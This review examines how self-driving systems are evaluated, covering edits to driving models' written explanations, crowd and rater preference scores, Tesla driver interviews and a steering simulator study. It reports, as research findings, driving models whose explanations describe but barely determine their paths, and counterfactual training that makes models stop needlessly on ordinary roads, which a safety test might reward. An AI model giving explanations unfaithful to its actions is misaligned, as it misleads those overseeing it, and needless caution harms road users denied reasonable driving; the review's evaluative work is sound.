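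Any change of wording might slightly affect a model's output, so the researchers also paraphrased each explanation without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. *CARE-Drive* has no such control but could easily add one. For comparison, the researchers also blanked out the cameras. The table gives the average shift of the path in metres.

| Model | Decision changed in the text | Text deleted | Cameras blanked | Path ends on the stated side |
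|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 | Too few cases |

Changing the meaning of the text never had more than about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues call this a weak coupling, but a car with no cameras is an extreme case to compare against. For Alpamayo-1.5, the changed decision moved the end of the path by about two metres, which could be the difference between giving a cyclist enough room and hitting them.

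A small effect is also not always a fault. If someone edits the text to say the road is clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should ignore the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of this research, proposes that removing a critical object from the written reasoning should change the trajectory predictably. That seems undesirable when the object is a pedestrian who is still in plain view.

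The last column covers unedited explanations that included a move to the left or right. AutoVLA nearly always ended up on the side given in its explanation, and did so in 187 of 202 cases on a second set of scenes. Yet changing the decision in the explanation had little effect, and deleting the text had more. The explanations describe the path well but do little to determine it, and a reward for matching the two cannot detect this.

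Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. It responded most to edits, but its path ended on the stated side less than half the time. The measure may be partly responsible, because a car that nudges right around a truck on a road that bends left will still end up to the left of where it started. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane would be fairer. Deleting the model's explanation shifted the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, so the model seems to need no text to drive, but misleading text can still push it off course.

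Other tests of the same models have given mixed results. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites VLADriveBench, a benchmark that involves editing the models' explanations in a driving simulator. In those tests, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning shaped its actions, but ORION's did not. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 explanations that called for incompatible behaviours, and its path stayed the same every time. However, they tried this on only one scene, so it is weak evidence against the other results. Explanations most likely have a partial influence on Alpamayo-1.5's actions and almost none on ORION's.

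*Drive the Thoughts* also cites Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data and found that the path moved 5.3 times as far when the explanation changed as when it did not. This doesn't show that the explanation affects the path, because a large disturbance would tend to change both even if neither affected the other. A changed explanation is still a useful alarm, which is what Priyadershi and Frtunikj wanted it for.

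### Editing the scene

A driving model can respond to the right things on the road and still give a false explanation of its behavior. For tracking, the response matters more, because a cyclist is affected far more by whether the car leaves enough room than by whether its explanation is honest. Removing something from the scene and observing what the car does is therefore a more direct test than examining its explanation.

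Manalu and colleagues erased the objects the models had named in their explanations, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing objects, which is encouraging. The new paths did not always match the new explanations, but the researchers give only examples of this, not a rate. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, applied the same idea to a wider set of questions about images, including driving scenes. They edited the things a model had cited and found that its answers and explanations often did not fit the edited image.

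If researchers erase only the relevant object, they can't tell whether the model would have reacted to any change. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) tested this with videos of the moments before an accident, masking either the object that caused it, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People changed their decision mostly when the cause was masked. Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in about 46% of cases whichever of the three was masked, and most of the other models were similarly indiscriminate.

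This is a clear failure of selectivity, at least for small open models with one to seven billion parameters. A useful check would be to run the same video through the model twice and measure how often the decision changes. If that figure is also near 46%, the models are answering erratically more than they are reacting to the wrong things.

Oh and Lee mainly studied the popular remedy of training models to reason about counterfactuals, for instance by asking what would have prevented an accident. This made the models more cautious but no better at judging when caution was needed. On ordinary videos with no accident, versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with this training chose to stop or slow down in 61% to 69% of cases, compared with 12% to 25% for versions without it. A safety test might reward such a model. In the cyclist scene, it would probably stay behind the bicycle and give a thoughtful explanation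 for doing so.

*CausalDriveBench* offers a good way to choose what to edit. Chembu and colleagues sort the things in a scene into three kinds. A green light is "active" because it is the reason the car is moving. A pedestrian waiting by the crossing is "dormant" because they don't affect the car now but would if they stepped out. A parked car off to the side is a "distractor". Moving the pedestrian into the road should change the car's decision a great deal, while deleting the distractor should not change it at all. In the cyclist scene, an empty side road would be dormant because a car could pull out of it.

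They asked 13 models 7,285 questions about such scenes and also measured how well the models planned paths. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Accuracy had almost no correlation with planning error (r = −0.1). With only 13 models, the true correlation could still be moderately strong in either direction, so this is weak evidence that understanding and driving are unrelated. The results do show that a model can plan well without answering well, since UniDrive-VLA had the smallest planning error but came seventh on the questions.

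### Building the connection in

Some developers are trying to build the explanation into the decision. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) describes a model that drafts a plan in words, such as keeping its speed, predicts what would happen if it followed that plan, and can revise the draft before producing a path. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) describes a model trained on explanations taken from a conventional rule-based planner. As the planner drives, it records which constraints were active and which options it rejected, so the explanations reflect how it chose each path.

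That solves the problem of reconstructed explanations, but only for the planner. The network that learns from it could still learn to explain and to drive as separate skills, as AutoVLA seems to have done. Testers would need to edit the network's explanations too, with a paraphrase as a control, and check that the path changes when the reason changes but not when only the wording does.

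## Asking people which driving they find reasonable

A counterfactual test can show that a car's decision changes with a reason, but someone still has to judge which decision was better. A handful of experts did this in the Delft studies. Developers of driving software have asked larger groups and turned the answers into scores they can calculate for any new system.

### Choosing between two videos

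The self-driving company Motional ran an early study of this kind and published the data. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) built 92 traffic scenarios in a simulator and created 576 drives through them, several for each scenario. They showed people videos of two drives through the same scenario and asked which was more reasonable.

The 65 annotators worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each reported having driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and had to pass a test of easy pairs. Together they cast 40,560 votes on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 votes per pair.

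The researchers then tried to predict the preferences from 14 rules, such as avoiding collisions, leaving room for pedestrians and staying in lane. They calculated how badly each drive broke each rule. One predictor was a rulebook that specialists had written without seeing the votes. It gave no prediction for 118 pairs, mostly because it did not rank room on the left against room on the right. It predicted 78.9% of the others correctly. When the researchers used a small decision tree, trained on the votes, for the 118 undecided pairs, overall accuracy was 78.4%.

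Models that learned entirely from the votes did about as well or slightly better. Logistic regression reached 79.1%, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 82.3%. The median annotator agreed with the final labels 84.1% of the time.

| Majority's share of the votes | Pairs | Rulebook with decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57% | 61% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66% | 65% |
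| 70–80% | 325 | 72% | 76% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75% | 83% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 87% | 93% |

The models did little better than guessing when people were almost evenly split. This is hardly a fault, because a vote of 8 to 6 produces the same label as one of 14 to 0. A model can therefore be marked wrong on a pair even when nearly half the annotators agreed with it.

Some errors matter much more than others. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 people preferred the collision with the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that collision as better, but the logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. The random forest had the highest overall accuracy, so a company choosing a model on that basis would have picked it.

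The rulebook was wrong in a different way on another pair, in which the car either passed very close to a vehicle on its right or moved slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the second option, but the rulebook ranked the first higher because it puts staying on the correct side above leaving room. This pair is probably the closest the data come to the cyclist scene, since none of the scenarios includes a bicycle.

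In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) later checked a newer rulebook against the same votes and report that the two agree well. They also note that the result can depend on whether a clearance rule counts only the worst moment or adds up every moment.

### How Waymo's rater score works

Asking people to vote on every new system would be slow, so Waymo collects ratings once and reuses them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a scooter rider falling in front of the car. For the moment when the car must decide what to do, software proposes up to 64 paths, and a filter usually leaves fewer than 12. Trained raters choose three of these, at least one of them good, and score them.

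Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more if a path has several problems.

If these deductions are applied literally to the cyclist on the American road, following the cyclist scores 9 because it is inefficient, and overtaking scores 8 because it is illegal. In Britain, where this overtake is legal, it would score 10, more than following. The experts in Delft disagreed about whether to cross the lines, but here the deductions determine which option scores higher before any rater sees the road. The scoring guide also has no category for the cyclist's discomfort, unless a rater treats that as a safety problem.

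To score a new system, Waymo compares the path it plans with the three rated ones, at 3 and 5 seconds into the future. For each rated path, the calculation is:

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance, calculated separately for the forward and sideways directions, with the larger result used. At normal speeds, the permitted distances are 4 metres forward and 1 metre sideways at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. They shrink at low speeds. At each time, the system gets the highest score from any of the three paths. The final score is the average of these two scores, with a minimum of 4.

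Suppose the car starts at 4 metres per second, which reduces the permitted sideways distances to 0.64 and 1.14 metres. It overtakes, but is 0.8 metres to the side of the rated overtake at 3 seconds and 1 metre at 5 seconds. At 3 seconds, d is 1.26 and the score is 8 × 0.1^0.26, or 4.4. At 5 seconds, the car is within the permitted distance and gets the full 8. Its final score is 6.2, whether the 0.8 metres took it closer to the cyclist or farther away.

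A car that gently slowed to 2 metres per second to drop back from the cyclist would be 8 metres behind the rated following path after 5 seconds. If none of the three rated paths dropped back, the car would get 4 points, the lowest score possible even for a car that ran the cyclist over.

### Whether the ranking changes

An older measure scores a system by its distance from the human driver's path, so it counts even an excellent overtake as an error if that driver stayed behind the cyclist. Xu and colleagues compared this measure with the rater score for 19 systems and found only a mild correlation. One system, WayNet, was among the closest to the human path but had a lower rater score than most. Another, HMVLM, was farther from the human path than many systems but ranked near the top on rater score.

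The rater score agrees with measures of safety and progress better than distance to the human path does. In a supplement, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, 2026) reports a simulation in which the car drove along rated paths while other road users reacted to it. The path with the best rater score was also the best on measures such as collisions, leaving the road and progress 82% of the time, compared with 51% for distance to the human path. The remaining 18% are hard to interpret, because the raters may have made mistakes or may have noticed something that the other measures don't capture. The chance of noticing such things would be the main reason for asking people.

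The best systems may already be too good for the rater score to separate them from human drivers. *Poutine* (2025) reports a score of 8.13 for the recorded drivers' paths and 8.12 for its own model. These close scores don't prove that the model drives as well as a person, because the human path can lose points just for differing from the rated paths, and the score covers only a five-second plan in a recording that cannot react to the car. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore treats such scores as auxiliary indicators.

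Another popular score, EPDMS, combines rules about collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Trained human drivers score only about 0.9 out of 1 on it, largely because they lose points when they sometimes leave the middle of the lane or drive more slowly than the rules call for. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected situations of this kind and paired the human path with an alternative. In 41% of 1,166 test pairs, EPDMS ranked the path that a human annotator preferred higher, which is below the 50% expected by chance. But the researchers had looked for scenes in which they expected EPDMS to fail, so this figure is weak evidence of its accuracy in ordinary traffic.

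They also trained a vision-language model to choose between the paths, and it was right 76% of the time. Always choosing the human driver's path would have been right 78% of the time (912 of 1,166 pairs). The model was not told which path was the human one, so the comparison is a little unfair to the model. Still, a model could do well on this test by recognising human-like driving without weighing any reasons. The paper's main author also labelled every test pair, so the "human preference" is that of one person.

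For NVIDIA's newer method, *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked annotators more directly whether human driving that had broken a rule followed "reasonable driving practices" in that situation. They cut the recordings they had shown the annotators into 33,577 two-second clips, and the annotators had accepted the driving in about 85% of them. For example, the annotators accepted a car that crossed a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck, but not one that stayed in the opposite lane too long.

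The researchers trained a vision-language model to decide which of EPDMS's rules apply in each scene, and calculated the score from those rules alone. With this method, a randomly chosen reasonable clip outscored a randomly chosen unreasonable one about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS. When they ranked eight driving systems by each score, only the third and fourth systems swapped places, probably because most of the test scenes were ordinary ones in which obeying all the rules is also reasonable. Because the method can only switch rules off, it can excuse a car for crossing a line but cannot penalise one for staying behind a bicycle too long, which no EPDMS rule covers.

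Sun and colleagues also tested their method on the pairs from *DriveCritic*, after removing 304 that they considered ambiguous. The published figures suggest that the annotator had preferred the human driver in all 304. A score based on distance to the human path always picks that path. It was right in 608 of the remaining 862 pairs (70.53%), and would have been right in 912 before the removal, a difference of 304. There were also exactly 304 pairs in which the paths differed only in progress and the annotator preferred the slower human one. If those are the pairs they removed, the remaining test has no cases in which simply holding back was better.

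Some benchmarks don't ask people to judge the driving. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether each path was legal. A path that crossed a solid line got half marks, whatever the reason. Their own model matched these verdicts 97.6% of the time, but this figure only measures agreement between two models.

### What people mean by "reasonable"

Motional and NVIDIA both used the word "reasonable" in their questions without defining it, so the votes depend on what the annotators took it to mean. Lawyers have a similar problem with juries. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia has studied it in experiments since 2018, asking people what they consider average, ideal and reasonable in various situations. What they consider reasonable tends to fall between the average and the ideal. Tobia (2026) writes in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* that the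 evidence counts against the view that ordinary people intuitively weigh costs and benefits or apply a demanding moral standard.

Suppose people think the average driver leaves a cyclist 1 metre of room and the ideal driver leaves 2. They might call 1.5 metres reasonable. If drivers became more careless and the average fell to 0.6 metres, the gap people call reasonable might fall to 1.3, although a close pass would be no less dangerous or frightening. Custom can be a real reason to drive a certain way, since it makes traffic predictable, but a car that learned from these judgments would also learn some bad habits, and it would keep them until somebody collected new judgments.

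People may not hold software to the same standard as human drivers. *How to make a reasonable person* describes experiments in which people imagined a reasonable person by starting from the defendant, keeping what was normal and changing what was not. With an automated car, they would have to decide whether a reasonable version still has cameras on every side and never gets tired. If so, they might expect more of it than of a human driver. Sun and colleagues had annotators judge human driving but intend the resulting score for software, which assumes that the same standard applies to both.

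People seem to judge human and automated drivers by different standards, at least when assigning blame. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, gave people stories in which a car shared by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made an error, people put more blame on that one, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. So people may be too forgiving of software when there is also a human to blame. Because the stories were about deaths, the results may not carry over to a car that waits too long behind a bicycle. A simple test would be to show two groups the same video, labelled "human driver" for one and "automated car" for the other.

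### Seven drivers and three cyclists

Even if everyone understood the question the same way, the result would depend on who voted. Suppose ten people compare three manoeuvres in the cyclist scene: a pass with a 1-metre gap, a pass with a 2-metre gap, and dropping back. Seven are drivers who never cycle. They like the narrow pass best, because the car hardly crosses the line, and they like dropping back least. The other three are cyclists, who like the wide pass best and the narrow one least.

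| Comparison | Seven drivers | Three cyclists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow pass or wide pass | Narrow | Wide | Narrow, 7 to 3 |
| Narrow pass or dropping back | Narrow | Dropping back | Narrow, 7 to 3 |
| Wide pass or dropping back | Wide | Wide | Wide, 10 to 0 |

The narrow pass wins the vote against each of the other two options, although every cyclist ranks it last. The drivers might care only slightly about the difference while the cyclists are frightened, but a vote doesn't record how strongly someone prefers an option.

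The method of counting matters too. With six drivers and four cyclists, the narrow pass would still beat the wide one by 6 to 4. But Helou and colleagues derived their labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each drive a single score based on all its comparisons. When every pair has the same number of votes, the drive with the most votes overall comes first. The wide pass would have 14 votes (4 against the narrow pass and 10 against dropping back) and the narrow pass 12. The wide pass would therefore be labelled more reasonable, although six of the ten people chose the narrow one. That result seems better for the cyclist, but it arises only because both groups disliked dropping back. Without that third option, the narrow pass would have won.

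Testers could publish each group's votes separately. They could also rule out a manoeuvre that most of the people it endangers find unacceptable. The existing data can't be used this way because Motional required its annotators to have extensive driving experience, which excluded people who cycle because they don't drive.

What voters see probably also influences their votes. Waymo's raters look at maps and at images from the car's cameras, which show the cyclist some distance ahead. The cyclist would hear an engine close behind and not know what the driver was going to do. Someone watching from the pavement might mostly notice that a car had crossed a double line. A tester with a simulator could show the same manoeuvre from all three positions and check whether the votes change.

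### Hindsight

Waymo's raters can also move forward in the recording and see what everybody did next. This helps them spot collisions, but it may make a reckless pass on a blind bend look fine because nobody happened to be coming. In experiments with short stories, people judge the same decision less reasonable if it turns out badly, and some researchers think this is not a bias. They may be right about court cases, but the effect is a problem in a test of tracking, because a car can respond only to what it can detect at the time.

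The simplest solution is to stop the video when the car has to decide and ask people what it should do. To measure the effect of hindsight, a tester could show one group an ending where the road stays clear and another an ending where a lorry appears. If the groups judge the same decision differently, the difference is due to the ending.

### Using votes to test tracking

A high preference score is evidence of agreement with the raters, but car A, which always follows, could get one on any set of scenes where the raters preferred following. The clips are also too short to show some reasons. *DriveJudge* uses two seconds of driving and *DriveCritic* four, so a car that has just caught up with a cyclist looks the same as one that has been behind the cyclist for a minute.

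Votes could be much more useful if testers collected them on versions of one scene that differ in only one detail. For example, they could ask 100 people whether the car should pass or follow when an oncoming vehicle is 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds away. If 5, 30, 70 and 90 of them choose passing, the majority switches from following to passing somewhere between 5 and 7 seconds, and the testers can check whether the car does too.

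A tester could do the same with the time the car has spent behind the cyclist, using longer videos. Drivers' votes might hardly change between 5 seconds and a minute, while cyclists' votes might shift steadily towards passing or dropping back. The tester would then have two curves to compare the car with, and would have to say which one the car should follow.

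## Evidence from drivers of partially automated cars

Drivers who supervise partially automated cars sometimes have to grab the steering wheel, so they know things about the software that people who rate videos of a car don't. Researchers at Delft have tried to use that experience to test for meaningful human control. They searched interviews with Tesla drivers for signs of tracking and tracing, and they ran a simulator experiment that compared drivers' reported feelings with measurements from the steering wheel.

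### The Tesla interviews

Sina Nordhoff collected the interviews for an earlier project on how people use Tesla's software. She recruited 103 drivers, mostly in North America, through Tesla groups on social media and through referrals, and spoke to them over Zoom for an average of 78 minutes. Suryana and colleagues later analysed 99 of the interviews twice. Nordhoff had not asked the drivers about meaningful human control, so the analysts had to look for evidence of it in answers to questions about safety, trust and everyday use.

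The drivers had access to two Level 2 systems. Autopilot is meant for highways, and Full Self-Driving Beta extends it to other roads. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reports that drivers in the United States and Canada have used the Beta since October 2020. Tesla chose the Beta users partly by their safety scores, so these users may well be more careful and fonder of the technology than Tesla drivers in general.

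Neither analysis gives the software's version numbers. The first results from the interviews appeared in February 2023, so the software is at least that old, and the drivers were recalling several versions of it. One driver said that automatic lane changes used to cut people off but had become about as safe as the driver's own.

Tesla has changed its driver-assistance systems a lot since the interviews. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention. In 2024 it rebuilt Full Self-Driving's city driving around a neural network trained on video, and replaced "Beta" in the name with "Supervised". The interviews are therefore poor evidence about a Tesla bought today, but they still show what a tester can and can't learn by asking drivers.

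### Feeling safe when the car does something else

In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) asked whether drivers feel safe when the car tracks their reasons and unsafe when it doesn't. They wrote a program to find passages where a word about driving, such as "brake", appeared within 20 words of one about feelings, such as "safe", "relax" or "trust". They then read each passage and judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want. The table shows their combined counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping lane.

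| What the driver expressed | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Going by these counts, feeling unsafe is a reliable sign that the car did not follow the driver's reasons, but feeling safe is a much weaker sign that it did, because about a quarter of the "safe" passages described a car that had not.

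Some of those drivers felt safe because they could easily overrule the car. One kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked for no reason. Another braked manually whenever the car slowed too late for a stop sign, and had "never felt unsafe". Others assumed the car's decisions were better than their own. One said the car would move into a lane that didn't look any faster but turned out to be faster about ten seconds later.

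That last case is a strange example of a car ignoring its driver's reasons, because the driver presumably wanted to get ahead and the car helped. In another passage that the researchers counted as untracked, the driver liked that the car kept its turn signal on through the whole lane change, when human drivers often let it blink only a couple of times. The car surprised both drivers, but it can do that without acting against their reasons. Counting these two passages as tracked would leave 11 mismatches out of 54.

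The perfect score for unsafe passages has a different problem, which is that the researchers judged both the car's behaviour and the driver's feelings from the same few sentences. A driver who calls the braking unsafe has more or less said they didn't want it, so the two judgments were almost certain to match. It would be better if one person judged the car's behaviour from a recording, without hearing the driver's opinion, and another person coded the opinion.

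The search also missed some feelings because its terms did not include words such as "scary" or "nervous". The terms did include "safe" and "comfort", which also match "unsafe" and "uncomfortable". Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other wordings.

They conclude that drivers often didn't mind when the car ignored their reasons in harmless situations, but that in dangerous ones this always led to low trust and a feeling of being unsafe. For example, a car that joins a highway too slowly frightens its driver. "Always" is too strong, because the counts are sorted by driving task rather than danger, and one driver who had to brake for a long truck turning into the lane still described getting "pretty comfortable" with the system. In the dissertation, Suryana concludes more modestly that perceived safety is a partial proxy for tracking and works only where safety is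 clearly at stake.

This limits what a tester can learn about the cyclist scene. Waiting behind a bicycle is not dangerous for the person in the car, and drivers' feelings are least informative in such situations.

### Four safety features

For the second analysis, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, went back to the same interviews and looked at four safety features. They checked whether each feature, as the driver described it, had worked the way Tesla says it should, and whether the driver had expressed safety or trust. They used the first check to represent the manufacturer's expectations and the second to represent the driver's. These are the situations that drivers described:

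| Feature | Met both expectations | Met only Tesla's | Met neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot monitoring | Showed vehicles in the blind spot | None | Sunlight blinded a camera |
| Lane departure avoidance | Held the lane on long trips; spared the driver small corrections | Held the lane but passed too close to objects | Stayed in the wrong lane |
| Collision warning | Warned of a danger the driver had not seen | Warned about cars that were still far away | Gave false alarms; missed hazards; sounded after reboots |
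| Automatic emergency braking | Braked in an unexpected situation | Prevented a collision, but in a way the driver disliked | Braked for nothing; missed obstacles |

Blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance did best, with more than 80% of mentions positive on both counts. One driver who is blind on the whole right side valued the blind spot display because it reduced the risk of accidentally merging into someone. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. Drivers credited them with preventing crashes but also complained of "phantom braking", in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there.

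The column for features that met only Tesla's expectations is the most relevant to reasonable driving. One driver described a car that stayed in its lane and hit nothing but came far too close to a row of parked vehicles. That behaviour might well pass safety validation, but the driver found it very stressful.

Suryana and colleagues found no passage in which a driver felt positive about a feature that had not worked as intended. That seems to contradict the earlier analysis, in which 13 passages described drivers who felt safe although the car had not tracked their reasons. But the two analyses covered different passages and used different definitions. The earlier one compared drivers' feelings with whether the car had tracked their reasons. The later one used feeling safe as the measure of whether the car had met the driver's expectations, so it could not count a case as a failure if the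 driver felt safe but the car had not tracked their reasons. This was an odd choice of measure, because the earlier analysis had already found such cases.

Tesla's own descriptions are not a clear standard either. Its manual warns that weather can interfere with the sensors, so a camera blinded by the sun is arguably behaving as Tesla said it might, but the researchers counted this as a malfunction. They did the same when the car stayed in the wrong lane, though they noted that the feature was doing its job by keeping the car in a lane. No second person checked the classifications.

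The analysis covers only safety and considers only the expectations of the driver and the manufacturer, not those of people outside the car, such as the cyclist.

### Hands, eyes and responsibility

Suryana and colleagues assessed tracing by treating the driver as the person responsible for the car, because Tesla's instructions assign the driver that role. Earlier assessments had mostly relied on crashes or hypothetical cases. Theirs used drivers' answers about whether they kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to correct the car and accepted responsibility for it. They grouped the answers into themes and kept the themes that at least five drivers had mentioned.

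| Topic | Theme | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Both hands on the wheel | 39 |
| Hands | One hand on the wheel | 13 |
| Hands | Depends on Autopilot or Full Self-Driving | 16 |
| Alertness | Watching the surroundings | 17 |
| Alertness | Different on highways | 7 |
| Alertness | Depends on Autopilot or Full Self-Driving | 26 |
| Readiness | Prepared to steer | 19 |
| Readiness | Prepared to use the pedals | 10 |
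| Readiness | Depends on Autopilot or Full Self-Driving | 28 |
| Responsibility | Agreed that the driver keeps control and responsibility | 19 |

These numbers count mentions, and one answer could fall under several themes, so 39% is not necessarily the share of drivers who kept both hands on the wheel. The difference between the two systems is clearer. Drivers held the wheel and stayed ready to act with Full Self-Driving Beta, which they considered more likely to make mistakes, but relaxed with Autopilot on a quiet highway. One rested both hands under the wheel and would "jiggle the wheel a little bit" in response to the car's attention prompts. Another no longer paid full attention on familiar roads.

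Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) reported in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* that drivers had become complacent with Autopilot over time. Some hung weights on the steering wheel to drive hands-free, and some fell asleep.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully meets the conditions of meaningful human control. They classify keeping both hands on the wheel as a matter of knowledge, but a driver who jiggles the wheel to silence a reminder already knows the rule. This driver lacks the habit of following it, so a training course that explains the rule again probably won't help.

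According to the dissertation, drivers' sense of responsibility also declined in routine, low-risk driving. The interviews support this less directly than they support the decline in attention. The only theme on responsibility was that drivers accepted it, and one driver said it would be useless to blame Autopilot in court. However, because of the five-driver minimum, the table would not have shown a denial of responsibility by four drivers. Drivers seem to keep believing they are liable while they gradually stop doing the things that would let them prevent a crash.

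One of Suryana's propositions is that people keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, every improvement in the software makes the driver a worse supervisor, which is a strong argument against relying on supervisors. The proposition is a poor guide to design, because a car that seems dangerous enough to keep its driver alert either is dangerous or misleads the driver.

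### A simulator in which the automation always fails

Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to tell. In a simulator, researchers can record what the driver and the car do at each moment and ask for the driver's opinion a minute later.

The model for this came from research on firefighting robots. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) asked a focus group of five experts how to measure control over a robot that hands morally sensitive decisions to a firefighter and makes the rest itself. They proposed recording the firefighter's responses during a simulated mission, asking for ratings, and then interviewing the firefighter about the reasons behind the outcome.

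George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, adapted this approach to cars. They recruited 24 students and researchers at Delft, aged 23 to 36. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and drove along a two-way country road with oncoming traffic for about 100 seconds at a time, overtaking slower vehicles. The speed was fixed at 50 km/h and participants could only steer. They drove once without automation and then eight times with it, four times in each of two modes, in random order.

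In shared control, the driver and the automation steer at the same time, each pushing against the other. In alternating control, the automation steers alone until the driver applies more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel. The automation then gives up control completely, and gradually takes it back once the driver's torque has stayed below that level for more than a second.

At some point in every automated drive, the automation steered the car towards a motorcycle without warning, as if its sensors had missed it. The car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver stepped in. The researchers had told participants that the automation was still in development and might cause collisions.

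After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five were based on three of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed, and the other two concerned safety and trust. George and colleagues left out the fourth property, the moral operating domain, because it was the same in both modes.

They then predicted how the ratings would relate to the telemetry, the data recorded by the simulated vehicle. The most informative metric in the telemetry is steering conflict, calculated by multiplying the opposing forces on the wheel. If the driver pushes left with 1 newton metre and the automation pushes right with 0.5, the conflict at that moment is 0.5. If both push the same way, the conflict is zero. The researchers averaged these values over the whole drive.

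### One confirmed prediction out of fifteen

A minus sign in the third column of this table means George and colleagues expected the rating to fall as the metric rose. The slope is the estimated change in the rating when the metric rises by what seems to be one standard deviation.

| Rating | Metric | Predicted | Slope | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Reaction time | − | 0.238 | 0.014 |
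| | Strongest steering force | − | 0.038 | 0.666 |
| | Steering reversals | − | −0.178 | 0.086 |
| | Jerkiness of the path | − | −0.148 | 0.083 |
| | Shortest time to collision | + | 0.033 | 0.621 |
| The car understood my intentions | Steering conflict | − | −0.344 | 0.001 |
| | Takeovers | − | −0.019 | 0.880 |
| I understood the car | Steering conflict | − | −0.130 | 0.203 |
| | Steering reversals | − | −0.038 | 0.720 |
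| We were working together | Steering conflict | − | −0.110 | 0.307 |
| | Strongest steering force | − | −0.080 | 0.402 |
| | Steering reversals | − | 0.061 | 0.565 |
| | Takeovers | − | −0.176 | 0.167 |
| I felt responsible | Takeovers | + | 0.182 | 0.900 |
| | Deviation from the automation's path | + | −0.022 | 0.769 |

George and colleagues found, as predicted, that the more a driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions.

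If none of the predicted links existed and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one spurious result with a p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. George and colleagues did not correct for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For steering conflict this gives 0.001 × 15 = 0.015, which is still below 0.05, so that link remains statistically significant.

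The link with the next lowest p-value was in the opposite direction to the prediction. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported more control. The corrected p-value is 0.014 × 15 = 0.21, so this link could easily be due to chance.

If slower reactions really are linked to feeling more in control, complacency might explain it, since people who feel in control may see less need to hurry. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control produced both quicker reactions and higher ratings of control. But their model already adjusts for the steering mode, so a difference between the modes is weak evidence about how reactions and ratings are related within each one. George and colleagues also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. Under either explanation, the link counts against using felt control as a measure of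 safety, because the slower driver has less time to avoid the motorcycle.

The 14 other predictions may have failed partly because the study was small. The figures for the link between steering conflict and working together, for example, imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.32 to 0.10, so the true link could be nearly as strong as the confirmed one, or not exist. The model also included all the metrics at once, and overlapping metrics, such as conflict and takeovers, can mask each other.

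The confirmed link may not hold for all steering systems. The slope was −0.435 in alternating control but only −0.044 in shared control. Drivers in shared control normally feel forces on the wheel other than their own, so they may not take them as a sign of misunderstanding. This comparison was exploratory, as were many others. The dissertation reports 189 slopes, one for each pairing of nine metrics with seven ratings, in the combined data and in each of the two modes. Sixteen were significant at the 0.05 level, and chance alone would produce about nine.

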